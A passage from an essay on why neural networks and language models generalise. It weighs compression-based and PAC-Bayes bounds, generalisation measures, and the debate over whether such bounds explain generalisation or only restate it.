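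Gastpar and colleagues also call a validation set a "post hoc measurement" that gives little insight into why an algorithm generalises. In their view, a meaningful bound is a theory that predicts what learning algorithms will do. The language-model bounds fall between the two. They identify a property that guarantees generalisation, but researchers can tell whether a model has it only after training the model and measuring its description.

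### Measures that track generalisation

Researchers can also test an explanation by changing the training conditions and checking whether the proposed cause changes with the generalisation gap. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, did this for more than 40 complexity measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks and reported surprising failures of some measures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) looked at the worst cases instead of averages. Each of its 24 measures always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one setting.

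Zhang and Louis add that a measure should reflect how hard the data are to learn. They trained the same network on MNIST, on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and on CIFAR-10. The test errors clearly differed, but a well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure based on the trained weights gave nearly the same values for all three. A bound based on the probability that random weights produce a function that fits the training labels ranked two-class versions of the datasets correctly. Zhang and Louis acknowledge that they compute this bound with an approximation that ignores how networks learn features, and that the bound can't reflect any effect of the optimiser.

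The size of a weight file also does badly on this test. In Zhang and Louis's experiments, measures based on parameter counts were very stable under changes in the training settings. A file with two bits per parameter should be equally stable, but only because its size depends on almost nothing except the architecture. Requential code lengths depend strongly on the data, so using them addresses this part of the criticism for language models.

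Yang and colleagues' compression measure closely tracks the generalisation gap of image classifiers. In October 2026, they wrote that a central question is which notion of compression, "if any", explains generalisation, and that Occam-style reasoning about large networks is debated.

Part of that debate is about what has to be compressed. The information bottleneck approach measures how much a network's internal representations retain about the inputs. In its original form, the measure ignores how the network itself depends on the training set, so a network that has memorised that set can still appear highly compressed. Later work added a term for this dependence. Yang and colleagues prove that the term is at most the expected description length of the parameters, so it is small when that length is short.

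### Explanation or restatement

Wilson has given the most thorough defence of compression as an explanation. He thinks the puzzle comes from treating flexibility as a danger, and he proposes a "soft inductive bias" instead, which allows every solution but prefers some to others. He gives the example of a polynomial of order 15 with a penalty that grows with the order of each term, so that it uses high-order terms only when the data require them. In his tests, it matched or beat both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of order 15 at every sample size and level of data complexity. A similar polynomial of order 150 fits pure noise perfectly but still describes structured data reasonably well. On this view, neural networks that fit random labels are no more mysterious than this polynomial, and a prior that favours short descriptions expresses the same kind of preference as the penalty.

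Wilson also replies to the complaint that tight bounds apply to unrealistically compressed models. He says that networks trained in a small subspace often perform nearly as well as ordinary ones. That may be true of some image classifiers, but the first certified GPT-2 was 6.18 bits per token worse than the ordinary model. He also says that the more recent bounds for language models don't rely on such compression, which is fair for LLaMA2 and Pythia, apart from the rounding.

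In *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025), Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues question how much such bounds explain. They prove that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best achievable guarantee depends only on how much prior weight lies on models at each level of empirical risk. A good guarantee therefore requires a prior that already gave enough weight to models that do well, though this weight can be tiny. The first certified GPT-2 had a prior weight of about 2 to the power of −120,000, compared with about 2 to the power of −39 billion for the lookup table. But the bound doesn't explain why the good models should be among those the prior favours. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes the same dependence more favourably: if a learner's bias fits the data, so that a hypothesis with high prior probability has no training error, one should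 expect a smaller error on new data.

I think the charge of restatement is too strong if it means that the argument is circular. The description length and the loss on the sample don't involve any new text, and either could have been too large for a non-vacuous bound, as happens with random labels. Together they imply something about unseen text. The bound replaces one question with two others: why real text has short models that predict it well, and why gradient descent finds them.

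On the second question, Wilson calls it a "fascinating open question" why larger models seem to have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions. He suggests that as networks get larger, flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights hardly matter, take up a growing share of the space of possible weights. Flat solutions need less precision to describe, so they are more compressible. He supports this with experiments in which researchers drew random weights until the training loss was low, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. These results suggest the optimiser isn't essential for generalisation, at least in networks small enough to train by guessing.

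For language models, the closest thing to a prediction comes from extending Qiu and colleagues' curve of description length per parameter to models that nobody has trained yet. Training larger student models would test the prediction.
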